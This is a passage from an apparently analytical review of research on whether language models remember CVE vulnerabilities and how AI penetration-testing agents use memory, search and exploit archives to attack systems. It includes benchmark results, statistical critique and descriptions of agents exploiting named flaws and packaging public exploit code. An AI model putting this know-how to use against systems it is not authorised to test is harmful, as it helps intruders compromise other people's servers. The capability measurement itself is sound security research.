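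Kalai and colleagues reach the same result by comparing writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose the model has to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. Their bound on the share of false statements it produces, err, is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err_iiv is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. In the example, the model can't recognise the 20% of true pairings that it never saw. These are 10% of the whole mixture, so err_iiv is about 10% and twice that is 20%. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one, so |V|/|E| is already small, and for CVE numbers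 it is much smaller. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is also small after this first stage of training.

The 20% in this example is an average that weights each flaw by how often people write about it, and famous flaws take up most of the text. But 2,000 of the 2,550 flaws, or 78%, appear only once. A random sample from the CVE catalogue, like the one Abdullah and colleagues used, will mostly contain flaws that appear rarely or never in the model's training data. A minimum error rate of 20% is therefore compatible with a 95% failure rate on a random sample.

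### Where the theory fits CVEs badly

The biggest problem is copying. The calculation treats each sentence as an independent draw, but websites copy CVE records from one another wholesale. Few published CVEs can appear only once on the web, so for flaws from before the training cutoff, the theoretical minimum may be close to zero. (Developers often remove duplicates from training data, which would push it back up somewhat.)

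*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, found no statistical reason for this first stage of training to cause errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala gave the example of references to books and articles, which models are notorious for inventing. CVE numbers are much like references. When a model invents the number of a Jenkins flaw from 2016, the right one probably appeared several times in its training data, and the theorem doesn't explain why the model failed to retain it.

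CVE numbers are also not entirely arbitrary, since they include a year, which a model can often infer from the age of the software. The nature of the flaw is much less arbitrary, because the same kinds of mistake recur in similar products. The theory therefore applies better to the digits than to the nature of the flaw, which is the part an attacker needs.

The theory also assumes that people ask about flaws in the same proportions as those flaws appear in the training data, but an attacker asks about whatever software is running on the target. For flaws newer than the training cutoff, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data doesn't indicate how often the model will be wrong.

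Finally, the minimum applies to base models, whereas people mostly use models with further training, which can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues think these models still guess because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. VOOD is an exception because it rewards a model for answering "I don't know".

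A user can often detect a guess by repeating the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. An attacker's script could ask about a CVE several times in separate sessions and discard any answer that kept changing. Asking the model how sure it is may also help. Bhusal and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Llama3-70B were less accurate on multiple-choice questions about types of weakness when they reported lower confidence.

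Developers can also make obscure flaws appear more often in training data by generating more text about them. Ovadia and colleagues had a language model rewrite records from the National Vulnerability Database and other security documents as paraphrases, textbook chapters, blog posts and short questions and answers. They trained their own models on the results. They estimate that training the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, took about seven hours in total on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. None of the 13 security tasks they tested the models on requires a CVE number as an answer, so it isn't known how many individual records the models can recall.

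## Experiments that withhold the description or use flaws newer than the training data

A closed-book quiz tests whether a model can state a fact about a flaw when asked. During an attack, an agent (a model that runs commands and reads the results on its own) has to recall the fact unprompted and then use it. Researchers have studied this by having agents attack vulnerable software and varying whether the agent gets a description of the flaw and whether the flaw became public before or after the model's training cutoff.

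Researchers could measure recall fairly well by varying both whether the model is given a description of the flaw and whether the flaw is newer than its training data, but few have done so. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports enough figures to work out all four combinations for one model, GPT-4.1. The figures show no sign of recall, but GPT-4.1 did so poorly at the task that it could have remembered many of the flaws without scoring much higher.

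### Two conditions, four combinations

The table lists what an agent can use in each combination. "Discovery" means finding the flaw by examining the target, as with a zero-day, and "skill" means everything needed to turn knowledge of a flaw into a working attack.

| | Flaw older than the cutoff | Flaw newer than the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Description given | Reading, skill and any remembered exploit code | Reading and skill |
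| Description withheld | Memory, discovery and skill | Discovery and skill |

Comparing an agent's success with and without the description doesn't measure recall. If the flaw is newer than the training data, the model has nothing to recall, so the drop in success without the description only reflects how hard the flaw is to discover. For an older flaw, a small drop could mean that the model remembered the flaw or that it found the flaw easily.

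A better experiment withholds the description of every flaw and compares flaws older than the training data with newer ones. The agent might discover either kind, but it can only remember the older ones. If it does better on the older flaws, and they are no easier, recall is the likely reason.

A little algebra shows how large the difference should be. Let r be the share of older flaws that the model remembers, d the chance that it discovers a flaw it doesn't remember, and s the chance that it completes the attack once it knows what the flaw is. Without a description, its success rates are

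$$\text{older flaws} = s\,[\,r + (1-r)\,d\,], \qquad \text{newer flaws} = s\,d$$

and the gap between them is s × r × (1 − d).

For example, suppose a model remembers 40% of the older flaws, discovers 5% of those it doesn't remember, and successfully attacks half of the flaws it knows about. Without descriptions, it succeeds on 21.5% of the older flaws and 2.5% of the newer ones, a gap of 19 points. If it always gets a description, it knows about every flaw and succeeds on 50% of both groups, so the gap is zero even though it remembers 40% of the older flaws.

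Researchers who supply a description or a patch should expect to find little or no difference between older and newer flaws, whether or not the model recalls the older flaws well. Their experiment only tests whether remembering a finished exploit, or details of how to attack that particular software, helps someone who already has that information.

The formula also implies that recall is hard to detect in an unskilled agent. If the model in the example completed only 5% of its attacks instead of 50%, the gap without descriptions would shrink from 19 points to 1.9.

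### GPT-4 with and without the description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in open-source software, including WordPress plugins, a container tool and Python packages. GPT-4 had a terminal, a web browser, a search tool and a code interpreter. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it. Nine other models exploited none even with the description.

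The fall from 87% to 7% is very weak evidence about memory, because 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023. GPT-4 could have remembered only the other four: a database flaw in a WordPress plugin from 2021, two entries under a single CVE number from 2023, and an attack on online shops' databases from a 2017 academic paper. With the description, GPT-4 exploited all four of these and nine of the 11 newer flaws.

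Fang and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4 identified the right flaw without the description, whether or not it then exploited the flaw. It did so for five of the 15 flaws. They don't explain how exact the identification had to be. Naming the right type of attack is much easier than naming the right page and input field, which may be why GPT-4 exploited only one of the five.

They add that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the flaws newer than its training data. No whole number of flaws out of 11 gives that percentage, but five out of nine does, and nine is the number of newer flaws that GPT-4 exploited when it had the description. If they did divide by nine, all five flaws it identified were newer than its training data, and it identified none of the four it could have remembered. In that case, it must have found the five by examining the software or using its search tool, since it could not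 have recalled them.

Poor planning also held GPT-4 back. Without a description, it typically listed several kinds of attack, picked one and kept trying variations of it without going back to the others. A person who knew nothing about the flaw but tried each kind of attack on the list would probably have done better.

### Successes that don't involve the intended flaw

The 15 flaws are a very small sample. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built from 40 critical flaws in web applications. The agent gets the address of a running application and a list of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a secret database table, and it succeeds if it achieves any one. In one version, it also gets the flaw's description from the National Vulnerability Database. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three agent programs, with five attempts at each task.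 The best success rates were 25% with the description and 13% without it.

An agent can succeed on this test by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. One of the three programs, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions than with them, and the logs showed that it had been finding easier flaws than the ones described. In one task, the described flaw was in how a payroll system handles a value on its payroll page. AutoGPT instead got in through the login form, where the username field had a similar flaw that was easier to find.

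In another successful run without a description, the agent used sqlmap, a free tool that automatically tests web pages for database flaws. Sqlmap found the flaw in a billing system. The model then tried to write the attack itself and failed 12 times before the agent used sqlmap to extract the data. The 13% therefore includes successes that did not depend on remembering the intended CVE, and some that depended more on sqlmap than on GPT-4o.

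CVE-Bench can't provide both halves of a before-and-after comparison for a single model. All 40 flaws became public between 1 May and 14 June 2024, so for nearly any model they are either all older than the training cutoff or all newer. OpenAI first released GPT-4o during those same weeks, so its original training data can have contained few of them, if any. (Zhu and colleagues used a version from November 2024, which may have had some later data.)

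We can still make a rough comparison across models. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of CVE-Bench on four models with open weights or public access: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. These models came out a year or more after the flaws became public, so their training data probably included the CVE records.

With a simple agent and four attempts, these models succeeded on 15% to 20% of the tasks without the description and 24% to 35% with it. The description raised each model's success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, compared with 12 for GPT-4o's best results. If the newer models remembered these flaws well from training on the records, the description should have helped them much less than it helped GPT-4o, but it didn't. This is weak evidence because the agent programs and benchmark versions differ, but it fits the closed-book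 finding that models rarely remember an ordinary CVE.

More attempts also helped very little without a description. Qwen3's success rate was 14.7% on a single attempt and 15.0% after 16, so it was solving nearly the same six tasks every time. With the description, the extra attempts raised its rate from 16.8% to 27.5%. The six tasks may have flaws that are easy to find, or they may be the few that Qwen3 remembers. Reading the transcripts could probably show which, since an agent that remembers a flaw should go straight to the right page instead of trying several.

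Fan and colleagues then let each agent rewrite its own instructions and tools after every failure, within the same limit of 16 attempts. Success without the description rose from 15–20% with the unchanged agent to 25–37.5%. The models' weights stayed the same, so the models knew no more than before, and many of the earlier failures must have come from the way the agent worked. Better instructions may also have led the models to use knowledge they already had, in which case a test with a basic agent would underestimate recall.

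### From a fingerprint to a list of flaws, with web search

None of these experiments separately tests the step from a service fingerprint to a named flaw. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did test it separately in *PentestEval*, but with the help of web search. They built 12 vulnerable web systems and used ordinary scanning tools to record each one's open ports, software versions, page contents and fingerprints. They gave these profiles to nine models and asked for every weakness that might affect each system. The models wrote search queries, and a program ran them.

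On average, the models found 45% of the weaknesses that a panel of human experts had listed, and 39% of the entries on the models' own lists were correct. Claude 3.7 found the most (71%) and DeepSeek-R1 the fewest (21%). These scores measure lookup, though a model's memory may have influenced which searches it wrote. They suggest that models of that generation had difficulty producing a complete list of flaws from a fingerprint, even with web access.

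An attacker doesn't need a complete list, so it is more useful to know where the models did well. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap between each model's list and the experts' by dividing the number of weaknesses on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.61 for the system running Apache Struts, the framework exploited in the Equifax breach, and 0.55 for one running an old version of ShowDoc, a document-sharing tool. It was below 0.1 for three systems built on the web frameworks Flask, Spring Boot and FastAPI.

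All nine weaknesses in the Struts system have CVE entries. In the three systems with the lowest scores, 24 of the 36 weaknesses have none, because they are more general problems such as weak passwords and bad configuration. Nobody has published a record of these, so a model could not find them with a search engine or recall them from memory.

Yang and colleagues also tested the later steps of an attack separately, giving the models the experts' answer to each previous step. When the models judged which weaknesses actually applied to the system, their answers had an average overlap of 0.55 with the experts'. When they were given full details of a weakness and asked to write an exploit for it, 26% of the exploits worked, so s in the formula above was about a quarter.

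Searching Metasploit for a ready-made exploit worked even less often, in 5.6% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage for well-known flaws, because more than a quarter of the weaknesses across the 12 systems have no CVE entry and Metasploit is unlikely to have exploits for them. Still, it suggests that a model's ability to write new attack code can be more useful than access to an archive of existing exploits, at least when the weakness isn't well known.

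### Older and newer flaws when the agent has help

Two studies compare flaws from before and after the training cutoff on a larger scale, though mainly with the description or patch supplied.

Wang and colleagues collected 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, had found in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets the source code of the vulnerable version, a working copy of the program and, in the main version of the test, a short description of the flaw. It must produce an input file that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. Such a file is a proof of concept rather than a usable exploit. An attacker targeting a remote server also often lacks the source code that the agent is given.

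In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.1 Codex Max on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All came from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating real attacks on the kernel. Both models had a training cutoff of 30 September 2024. The agent received the patch for each flaw, had no internet access, and had to crash an unpatched kernel. The Max model, set to reason at greater length, took 12 minutes on average when it succeeded.

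The table gives the results for every model with a reasonable number of flaws on both sides of its cutoff. A positive gap means the model did better on older flaws, as expected if memory helps. The intervals in the last column use the standard formula for the difference between two proportions, which is only approximate where the counts are small.

| Model (study) | Older flaws | Newer flaws | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
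|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Wang and colleagues) | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | −0.6 | −8 to +7 |
| GPT-4.1 (Wang and colleagues) | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | +4.1 | 0 to +8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (Wang and colleagues) | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | −0.2 | −5 to +5 |
| o4-mini (Wang and colleagues) | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | −0.4 | −3 to +2 |
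| GPT-5.1 Codex (Pu and colleagues) | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | +3.0 | −17 to +23 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max (Pu and colleagues) | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | +6.2 | −13 to +26 |

Neither group of researchers found a statistically significant difference for any model. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination (test material in the training data) had a limited effect, and Pu and colleagues conclude that success "is not sensitive to" the cutoff date.

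The kernel data can't support a conclusion that strong. For GPT-5.1 Codex, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.483\times 0.517}{58}+\frac{0.452\times 0.548}{42}} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 20 points either side of the observed gap of 3. The data are therefore compatible with memory adding 23 points to the success rate on older flaws, and also with older flaws being 17 points harder. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real drop from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 385 flaws on each side of the cutoff. KernelCTF had produced 116 cases in total when Pu and colleagues collected theirs.

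They nevertheless rely on the null result later in the paper, when they compare their agent with SyzDirect, an older tool that tests the kernel with many inputs aimed at the patched code. For this comparison they switch to older flaws that SyzDirect can handle, arguing that the cutoff made no significant difference. Their agent succeeds on 67% of these, compared with 56% of the KernelCTF flaws. They attribute the higher rate to easier flaws, because an automated tool had already triggered every flaw in the older set. That is probably right, but their before-and-after comparison is too small to rule out some help from memory.

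First-try successes are a little more informative, because an agent that remembers a published exploit should often get it right at once. The Max model succeeded with its first program on six flaws, three of them newer than its training data, and the other model did so on ten, three of them newer. Since 42 of the 100 flaws are newer, an agent with no memory of any of them would average about 2.5 newer flaws among six first-try successes and about four among ten. The observed numbers are close to that, so they don't support the idea that the agents were reciting published exploits.

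One experiment in the kernel study also comes close to withholding the description. Pu and colleagues removed the message in which the developer explains each patch and gave the agent only the changed code. The Max model's success rate fell from 56% to 39%, and the other model's from 47% to 36%. The models evidently didn't remember these flaws well enough to make up for the missing explanation, even though researchers had published write-ups and exploit code for many of them. Pu and colleagues break this result down by how much each message had revealed. Breaking it down by cutoff date would have been a better test of memory, since the success rate of a model that remembered the older flaws should have fallen less on those.

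### The one comparison without a description

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on their test without the descriptions. It reproduced 3.5% of the flaws overall, and five of the 142 that were newer than its training data, which is also 3.5%. They don't give the total number of flaws behind the overall figure. If it was the full set of 1,507, GPT-4.1 must have succeeded on 52 or 53, of which 47 or 48 were older than the cutoff. (They also used a subset of 300 flaws for some experiments, but no whole number of successes out of 300 rounds to 3.5%.)

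On that assumption, GPT-4.1's results in all four combinations are:

| | Older flaws | Newer flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Description given | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Description withheld | about 3.5% | 3.5% |

Recall should matter most in the bottom row, but the gap there is zero. The 4.1-point gap in the top row is therefore less likely to come from memory, because a model that remembered the older flaws should have benefited at least as much without a description. The model o4-mini, tested on the same split of flaws, had no such gap in the top row, and chance is enough to explain the 4.1 points.

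The estimate of zero is still very uncertain. With only five successes among the newer flaws, a 95% interval suited to small counts runs from about −5 to +2 points. GPT-4.1 also succeeded on fewer than one in ten of the older flaws even with the description, so under the formula, remembering a quarter of them would produce a gain of at most about 2.4 points without a description, which is near the upper end of the interval. The data therefore don't rule out that GPT-4.1 remembered about a quarter of the older flaws but couldn't do much with the knowledge. The same comparison would be much more sensitive with a more skilled model.

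The flaws are also unlikely to be memorable, and a model that could recall Log4Shell perfectly might well recall none of them. OSS-Fuzz reports thousands of crashes, and most get only a short bug report and a fix. Wang and colleagues had to make their descriptions from the messages that accompanied the patches, and half of the descriptions are 24 words or shorter.

The scoring makes it harder than in CVE-Bench to succeed through some other flaw. An input that also crashes the patched version doesn't count, because it must have triggered something the patch didn't fix. Agents produced 759 such crashes across all the experiments, and nine of the flaws behind them were previously unknown. GPT-4.1's five successes on newer flaws without a description are therefore good evidence that it could sometimes find a particular flaw by reading the code. The same ability presumably explains many of its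 successes on older flaws.

### When newer flaws are harder, or easier

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that older and newer flaws are equally difficult. Automated tools tend to find the shallow bugs in a project first, so the bugs they find later may be harder to trigger. A model would then do worse on newer flaws even if it had no memory of the older ones. But new code brings new shallow bugs. If the newer flaws in a test were easier, this could cancel out a real advantage from memory and leave no gap in the results.

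Both groups of researchers checked whether the older and newer flaws differed in difficulty. Wang and colleagues compared the lengths of the known crashing inputs, since agents do worse when the input has to be long, and found similar lengths before and after the cutoffs. Pu and colleagues compared the shares of race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations happen in the wrong order. Race conditions were harder for the Max model, which reproduced 29% of them and 64% of the other flaws. They made up 24% of both the older and the newer group. The main types of memory error were also about equally common in both.

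These checks help, but they cover only a few of the things that make a flaw difficult. They might also miss a problem with how CyberGym's flaws were collected. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 from an existing collection that ended in July 2024 and gathered the 139 more recent ones themselves. For GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the newer group contains 142 flaws, so nearly all of them must come from those 139. Any difference between the two ways of collecting flaws would look like an effect of the training cutoff.

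The results with a description give a rough check on difficulty. If newer flaws are harder, an agent should do worse on them even with the description, so researchers can see whether the gap between older and newer flaws is larger without it. For GPT-4.1, the gap is smaller without the description. But the results with a description, in the top row of the table, are too imprecise to correct much for difficulty, and memory may still affect them, because a model may remember exploit code as well as the flaw.

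Dating the flaws is also difficult. Fang and colleagues use the date the CVE record was published, and Pu and colleagues use the date the patch was submitted. KernelCTF participants delay publishing their write-ups and exploit code so that users have time to update. If a developer submitted a patch in August 2024, the flaw counts as older than the September cutoff, but the model may have seen nothing about it except the patch. Such flaws dilute the older group because the model had little chance to learn them. Leaving out flaws from the last few months before the cutoff would make the test fairer but shrink an already small sample.

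The averages also mix famous flaws with obscure ones. If only one flaw in 50 were famous, a model might exploit nearly every famous flaw from memory and almost none of the rest, and the average would barely change. Most of the flaws in these experiments are obscure, so the averages, like ChatGPT's closed-book score on a random sample of CVEs, probably understate how often recall would help an attacker. This is why Sonnet 4.5's use of the Struts flaw on the Equifax copy is compatible with GPT-4.1's zero gap.

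Researchers could avoid the problem of difficulty by keeping the flaws the same and changing the training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained their own models on rewritten records from the National Vulnerability Database, so they already have most of what this would take. They could train a model on a random half of the records, then test it on flaws from both halves without descriptions. The two halves would be equally difficult and equally famous on average. The original model would still remember some flaws from its earlier training, but these would be spread evenly over both halves, so any advantage on the half in the new training data would come from recall.

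## Memory compared with lookup in penetration-testing agents

Attackers have no reason to keep a model away from a search engine, so most agents for penetration testing (authorised attacks meant to expose a system's weaknesses) can look things up. Researchers have compared a few of these agents with and without lookup and found that a stored, working exploit for the right flaw helps a lot, but general reference material makes little difference and occasionally does harm. For at least one well-known flaw, the model usually gave the CVE number without looking it up as soon as it saw the software version.

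### How agents look things up

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the lookup methods in current use. The most direct is exact matching. PentestAgent, for example, searches its database for the exact application and version it found while scanning. This rarely returns anything irrelevant, but it fails when the scan and the database use different names for the same software.

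Similarity search is more forgiving. A program cuts manuals and write-ups into chunks (of 750 words, in an agent called VulnBot) and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the agent's query in the same way and returns the chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and the document vector d:

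$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Vector search finds relevant text even when the wording differs, but it is bad at telling version numbers apart. "Apache 2.4.49" and "Apache 2.4.50" are almost the same string, so their vectors are almost the same too. In a hypothetical example, a query about 2.4.50 scores 0.92 against the right passage and 0.93 against one about 2.4.49, so the agent reads the wrong instructions. To reduce this problem, some agents add a keyword search or have another model re-rank the results.

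Other agents search the web by keyword or open a particular web address. Still others rely on a fixed table that links a fingerprint to a known flaw or a ready-made test. CHECKMATE, for example, turns Metasploit's exploits and the templates of Nuclei, a vulnerability scanner, into a list of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can use it, and the model only fills in details such as the address. An agent can also check a table first and ask the model only when the table has no entry, so it depends on memory only for less common software.

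The table compares these methods with recall.

| Method | Coverage | Freshness | Accuracy | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on product and version | Whatever the database lists under that name | As recent as the last update | High if the names and version ranges are right | Leads to a specific record |
| Similarity search | Only the documents someone has loaded | As recent as the last update | Confuses neighbouring versions | The log shows the passage |
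| Web search | Nearly everything public | Hours | Depends on the pages found | Gives an address |
| Fixed table | Small | Someone has to maintain it | High for entries someone has tested | Leads to a specific entry |
| Recall | Broad for famous flaws, thin for obscure ones | Ends at the training cutoff | Good for famous flaws, often invented for obscure ones | None |

Recall looks poor on this list, but it has the practical advantage that the model doesn't have to decide to consult its memory or think of a good query. Agents, by contrast, often fail to use the lookup tools they have.

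### Six agents with and without their knowledge bases

Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source penetration-testing agents and two general-purpose coding agents on 22 web-hacking challenges. They chose the challenges from a set of 104 that XBOW, an AI security company, had commissioned. An agent solves a challenge by finding a hidden string called a flag. All the agents used the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and attempted each challenge twice. A flag earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130.

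The researchers then removed the knowledge base from six agents, meaning the reference material or attack scripts each agent can draw on, and reran the challenges. The flag counts below are calculated from the published scores.

| Agent | Score with | Score without | Flags with (of 44) | Flags without (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
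| XBow-Comp | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |
| CyberStrike | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |

The results show that knowledge bases probably harmed one of the six agents, Cruiser, and had no overall effect on the other five, which found 137 flags in total with their knowledge bases and 137 without. Peng and colleagues conclude that knowledge bases often have a negative effect, which is too strong, although four of the six agents did score higher without one. LuaN1ao's score rose from 83 to 90 because it found one more easy flag and one more hard one, which could easily be luck with only two runs per challenge.

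Some of the agents seldom looked anything up, which makes the lack of effect less surprising. LuaN1ao completed a retrieval in only 22 of its 44 runs, and retrievals made up at most 1.8% of its actions in any run. Cruiser completed retrievals in nine runs. The model doesn't tend to use a reference tool on its own, and whether it does depends heavily on how the agent's designers describe the tool and prompt the model to use it.

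Cruiser's knowledge base contained examples of common login details, and the agent kept trying variations on them instead of looking for others. So it often got stuck at a simple login page before reaching the flaw it was supposed to exploit. Without the examples, it found the right username and password by itself.

In one of the subtler cases in the logs, two agents retrieved advice on forging login tokens, which had nothing to do with the challenge's solution, and both spent time on it before giving up. Another challenge required an unusual way of injecting a script into a web page. The agent retrieved text on the right general topic, but the text didn't cover the trick the agent needed, and it gradually concluded that the flaw was of some other kind. In a third case, an agent retrieved two useful-looking documents, tried the method in one, and never went back to the other.

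These results are weak evidence about whether looking up CVEs helps. Of the 22 challenges, 21 contain purpose-built flaws with no CVE number, so a vulnerability database would not have covered them. The knowledge bases mostly contained general attack techniques, which DeepSeek-V3.2 had presumably already learned in training. The two coding agents, which had only a simple prompt and ordinary tools, scored 72 and 69, more than most of the specialised agents.

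The remaining challenge does involve a CVE. CTFSOLVER found its flag in both runs with the knowledge base and in neither run without it. Easy flags are worth two points each, so these two misses account for CTFSOLVER's entire drop from 88 to 84 points.

### Naming the flaw and exploiting it

The known-CVE challenge runs version 2.4.50 of the Apache web server, which contains CVE-2021-42013. An attacker can use this flaw to read files outside the website's own folders and, in some configurations, to run commands. All 15 agents attempted it twice, for a total of 30 runs:

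- In 5 runs (17%), the agent found the Apache version but didn't connect it with the CVE.
- In 17 runs (57%), the agent named the right CVE but didn't build an exploit that reached the flag.
- In 8 runs (27%), it named the CVE and captured the flag.

The agents therefore named the right flaw in 25 of 30 runs. Peng and colleagues report that in most of these, the model gave the CVE number in its first reply after learning the version. That looks like recall, since the model had little opportunity to search. The result is also the closest so far to the missing closed-book test, in which a model is given a product and version and has to name a flaw.

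The test covers only one flaw, though, in one of the world's most widely used web servers, and all 30 runs used the same model. More runs would give a better estimate for this flaw but wouldn't show whether the model could do the same for an obscure one. In the five runs where the agent didn't name the CVE, it read the version number but ignored it and tried other attacks, so the model may well have known the CVE.

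The 57% figure understates the agents' ability. All 17 of those runs produced a working attack for reading files, but the agents never tried to extend it to running commands, which this challenge required. On a real server, reading files can be enough to find a password or a private key.

Six of the eight successes came from different agents, with one successful run each, and Peng and colleagues attribute them to luck in constructing the right attack. CTFSOLVER had the other two. Its knowledge base includes a proof of concept for this CVE, and it runs its stored proofs of concept against every page it finds, so it doesn't depend on the model to choose the right one.

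These numbers give a rough idea of how much lookup could help. Leaving out CTFSOLVER, the agents named the CVE in 23 of 28 runs (82%) and captured the flag in six of those 23 (26%), for an overall success rate of 21%. If a database had given them the name every time and nothing else had changed, their success rate would have risen only to 26%. If they had instead received a working exploit whenever they named the CVE themselves, it would have risen to 82%. Yang and colleagues also found that 26% of exploits worked when they gave models full details of a weakness. The matching percentages are a coincidence, but both results suggest that models of this kind had more trouble writing the attack than identifying the flaw.

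A stronger model can make up the difference. XBow-Comp captured this flag in one of two runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in both runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Peng and colleagues still recommend that agents have a continually updated CVE knowledge base to cover flaws newer than the model's training data. That is sensible, but this challenge doesn't test it, because the flaw dates from 2021, long before any of these models' cutoffs. CTFSOLVER's knowledge base helped because it contained a tested exploit, not because its information was newer than the model's.

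### Studies in which lookup helped more

Retrieval looks much more useful in *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025). Their agent uses Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which they trained further on penetration-testing material. When a step fails, the agent searches a store of its earlier successes and text from two hacking reference sites, HackTricks and Hacking Articles, then revises its plan.

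The agent was tested on six machines from VulnHub, a site that offers deliberately vulnerable systems for practice. The score for each machine is the share of its subtasks that the agent completed in the best of five runs. With retrieval, the further-trained model completed every subtask on two machines, Victim1 and WestWild. Its score rose by 0.20 on a third machine, by 0.16 on a fourth, and by smaller amounts on the other two.

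However, the agent may have looked up the answers. Hacking Articles publishes many walkthroughs of practice machines like these, and a walkthrough of the machine under attack would help far more than anything a real attacker could find about a company's server. Phung and colleagues say they kept the test machines out of the data for the further training, but they don't say the same about the retrieval store. Taking the best of five runs also exaggerates what a user could expect from a single attempt. The machines mostly require chaining weak passwords and bad configuration with software flaws, so this again tests looking up techniques more than CVEs.

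The same paper also reports a test of training knowledge into the model's weights instead. On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 hacking tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 10 tasks before the further training and 24 after it. On the 11 tasks based on real CVEs, which include Log4Shell, it went from three to six. The training material came from write-ups of more than 1,000 practice machines and from other security datasets, so the model learned how to plan attacks and use tools as well as facts about flaws. The improvement therefore can't all come from recall, but it suggests that training a model beforehand can help at least as much as giving it a library to search.

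### An archive of exploits that run

Public exploit code often doesn't work as downloaded, because it may need an old version of a programming language or a missing library, or its instructions may be incomplete. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with TermiAgent, an agent that has an archive of exploits prepared in advance by a language model.

They began with 228,139 CVEs from the past decade and identified 31,332 that might let an attacker run code remotely. They searched GitHub for exploits of these and excluded any that targeted Windows or needed someone to click through an interface. This left 2,185 repositories covering 694 CVEs. For each repository, a language model read the code, comments and documentation and filled in a standard form listing the programming language, dependencies, inputs and steps. From this form the system wrote a short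 manual and, where necessary, built a container, which bundles everything the exploit needs to run. This took 33 to 84 seconds on average, depending on the type of exploit, and produced 1,378 usable packages. The researchers added 1,077 exploits from Metasploit, covering 851 CVEs.

Even with no overlap, the two collections would cover at most 1,545 CVEs, or about 5% of the 31,332. A model may remember something about many of the rest, but perhaps only a sentence of description, whereas an archive entry contains code that someone has written and, ideally, run. An entry in TermiAgent's archive is less certain to work than CTFSOLVER's proof of concept, because a package can build correctly and still contain an exploit that fails.

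Mai and colleagues tested TermiAgent on 230 simulated hosts, each with one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. The agent received only the range of network addresses and had to gain control of a command line on the host in at least one of five attempts. Using the same model, DeepSeek-V3, TermiAgent succeeded on 128 hosts and VulnBot, an earlier agent, succeeded on 15.

TermiAgent also differs from VulnBot in how it plans and keeps track of earlier steps, so the archive doesn't explain the whole gap. The test also favors an archive. The hosts contain 30 CVEs, all remote code execution flaws in open-source software from the same decade, which are the kinds of flaws the researchers collected exploits for. An archive would do worse against randomly chosen servers, but attackers don't choose servers at random and may prefer ones they already have an exploit for.

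In this design, the language model is most useful before the attack, when it turns untidy public code into tools. It can do this without remembering any CVE, as long as it reads code well.

### Whether weaker models gain more from lookup

A model that remembers little has more to gain from a library, but it may also be worse at using one. The evidence is mixed on which effect is larger, and the answer seems to depend on what is in the library.

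TermiAgent's results suggest that ready-to-run exploits help weak models most. The small model Qwen3-8B gained control of 131 of the 230 hosts, compared with 91 for the much more capable GPT-5. Mai and colleagues also ran both models, and two others, on AutoPenBench. The table compares TermiAgent with the benchmark's own simple agent, which has basic tools but not TermiAgent's archive.

| Model | All 33 tasks: simple agent | All 33 tasks: TermiAgent | 11 CVE tasks: simple agent | 11 CVE tasks: TermiAgent |
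|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
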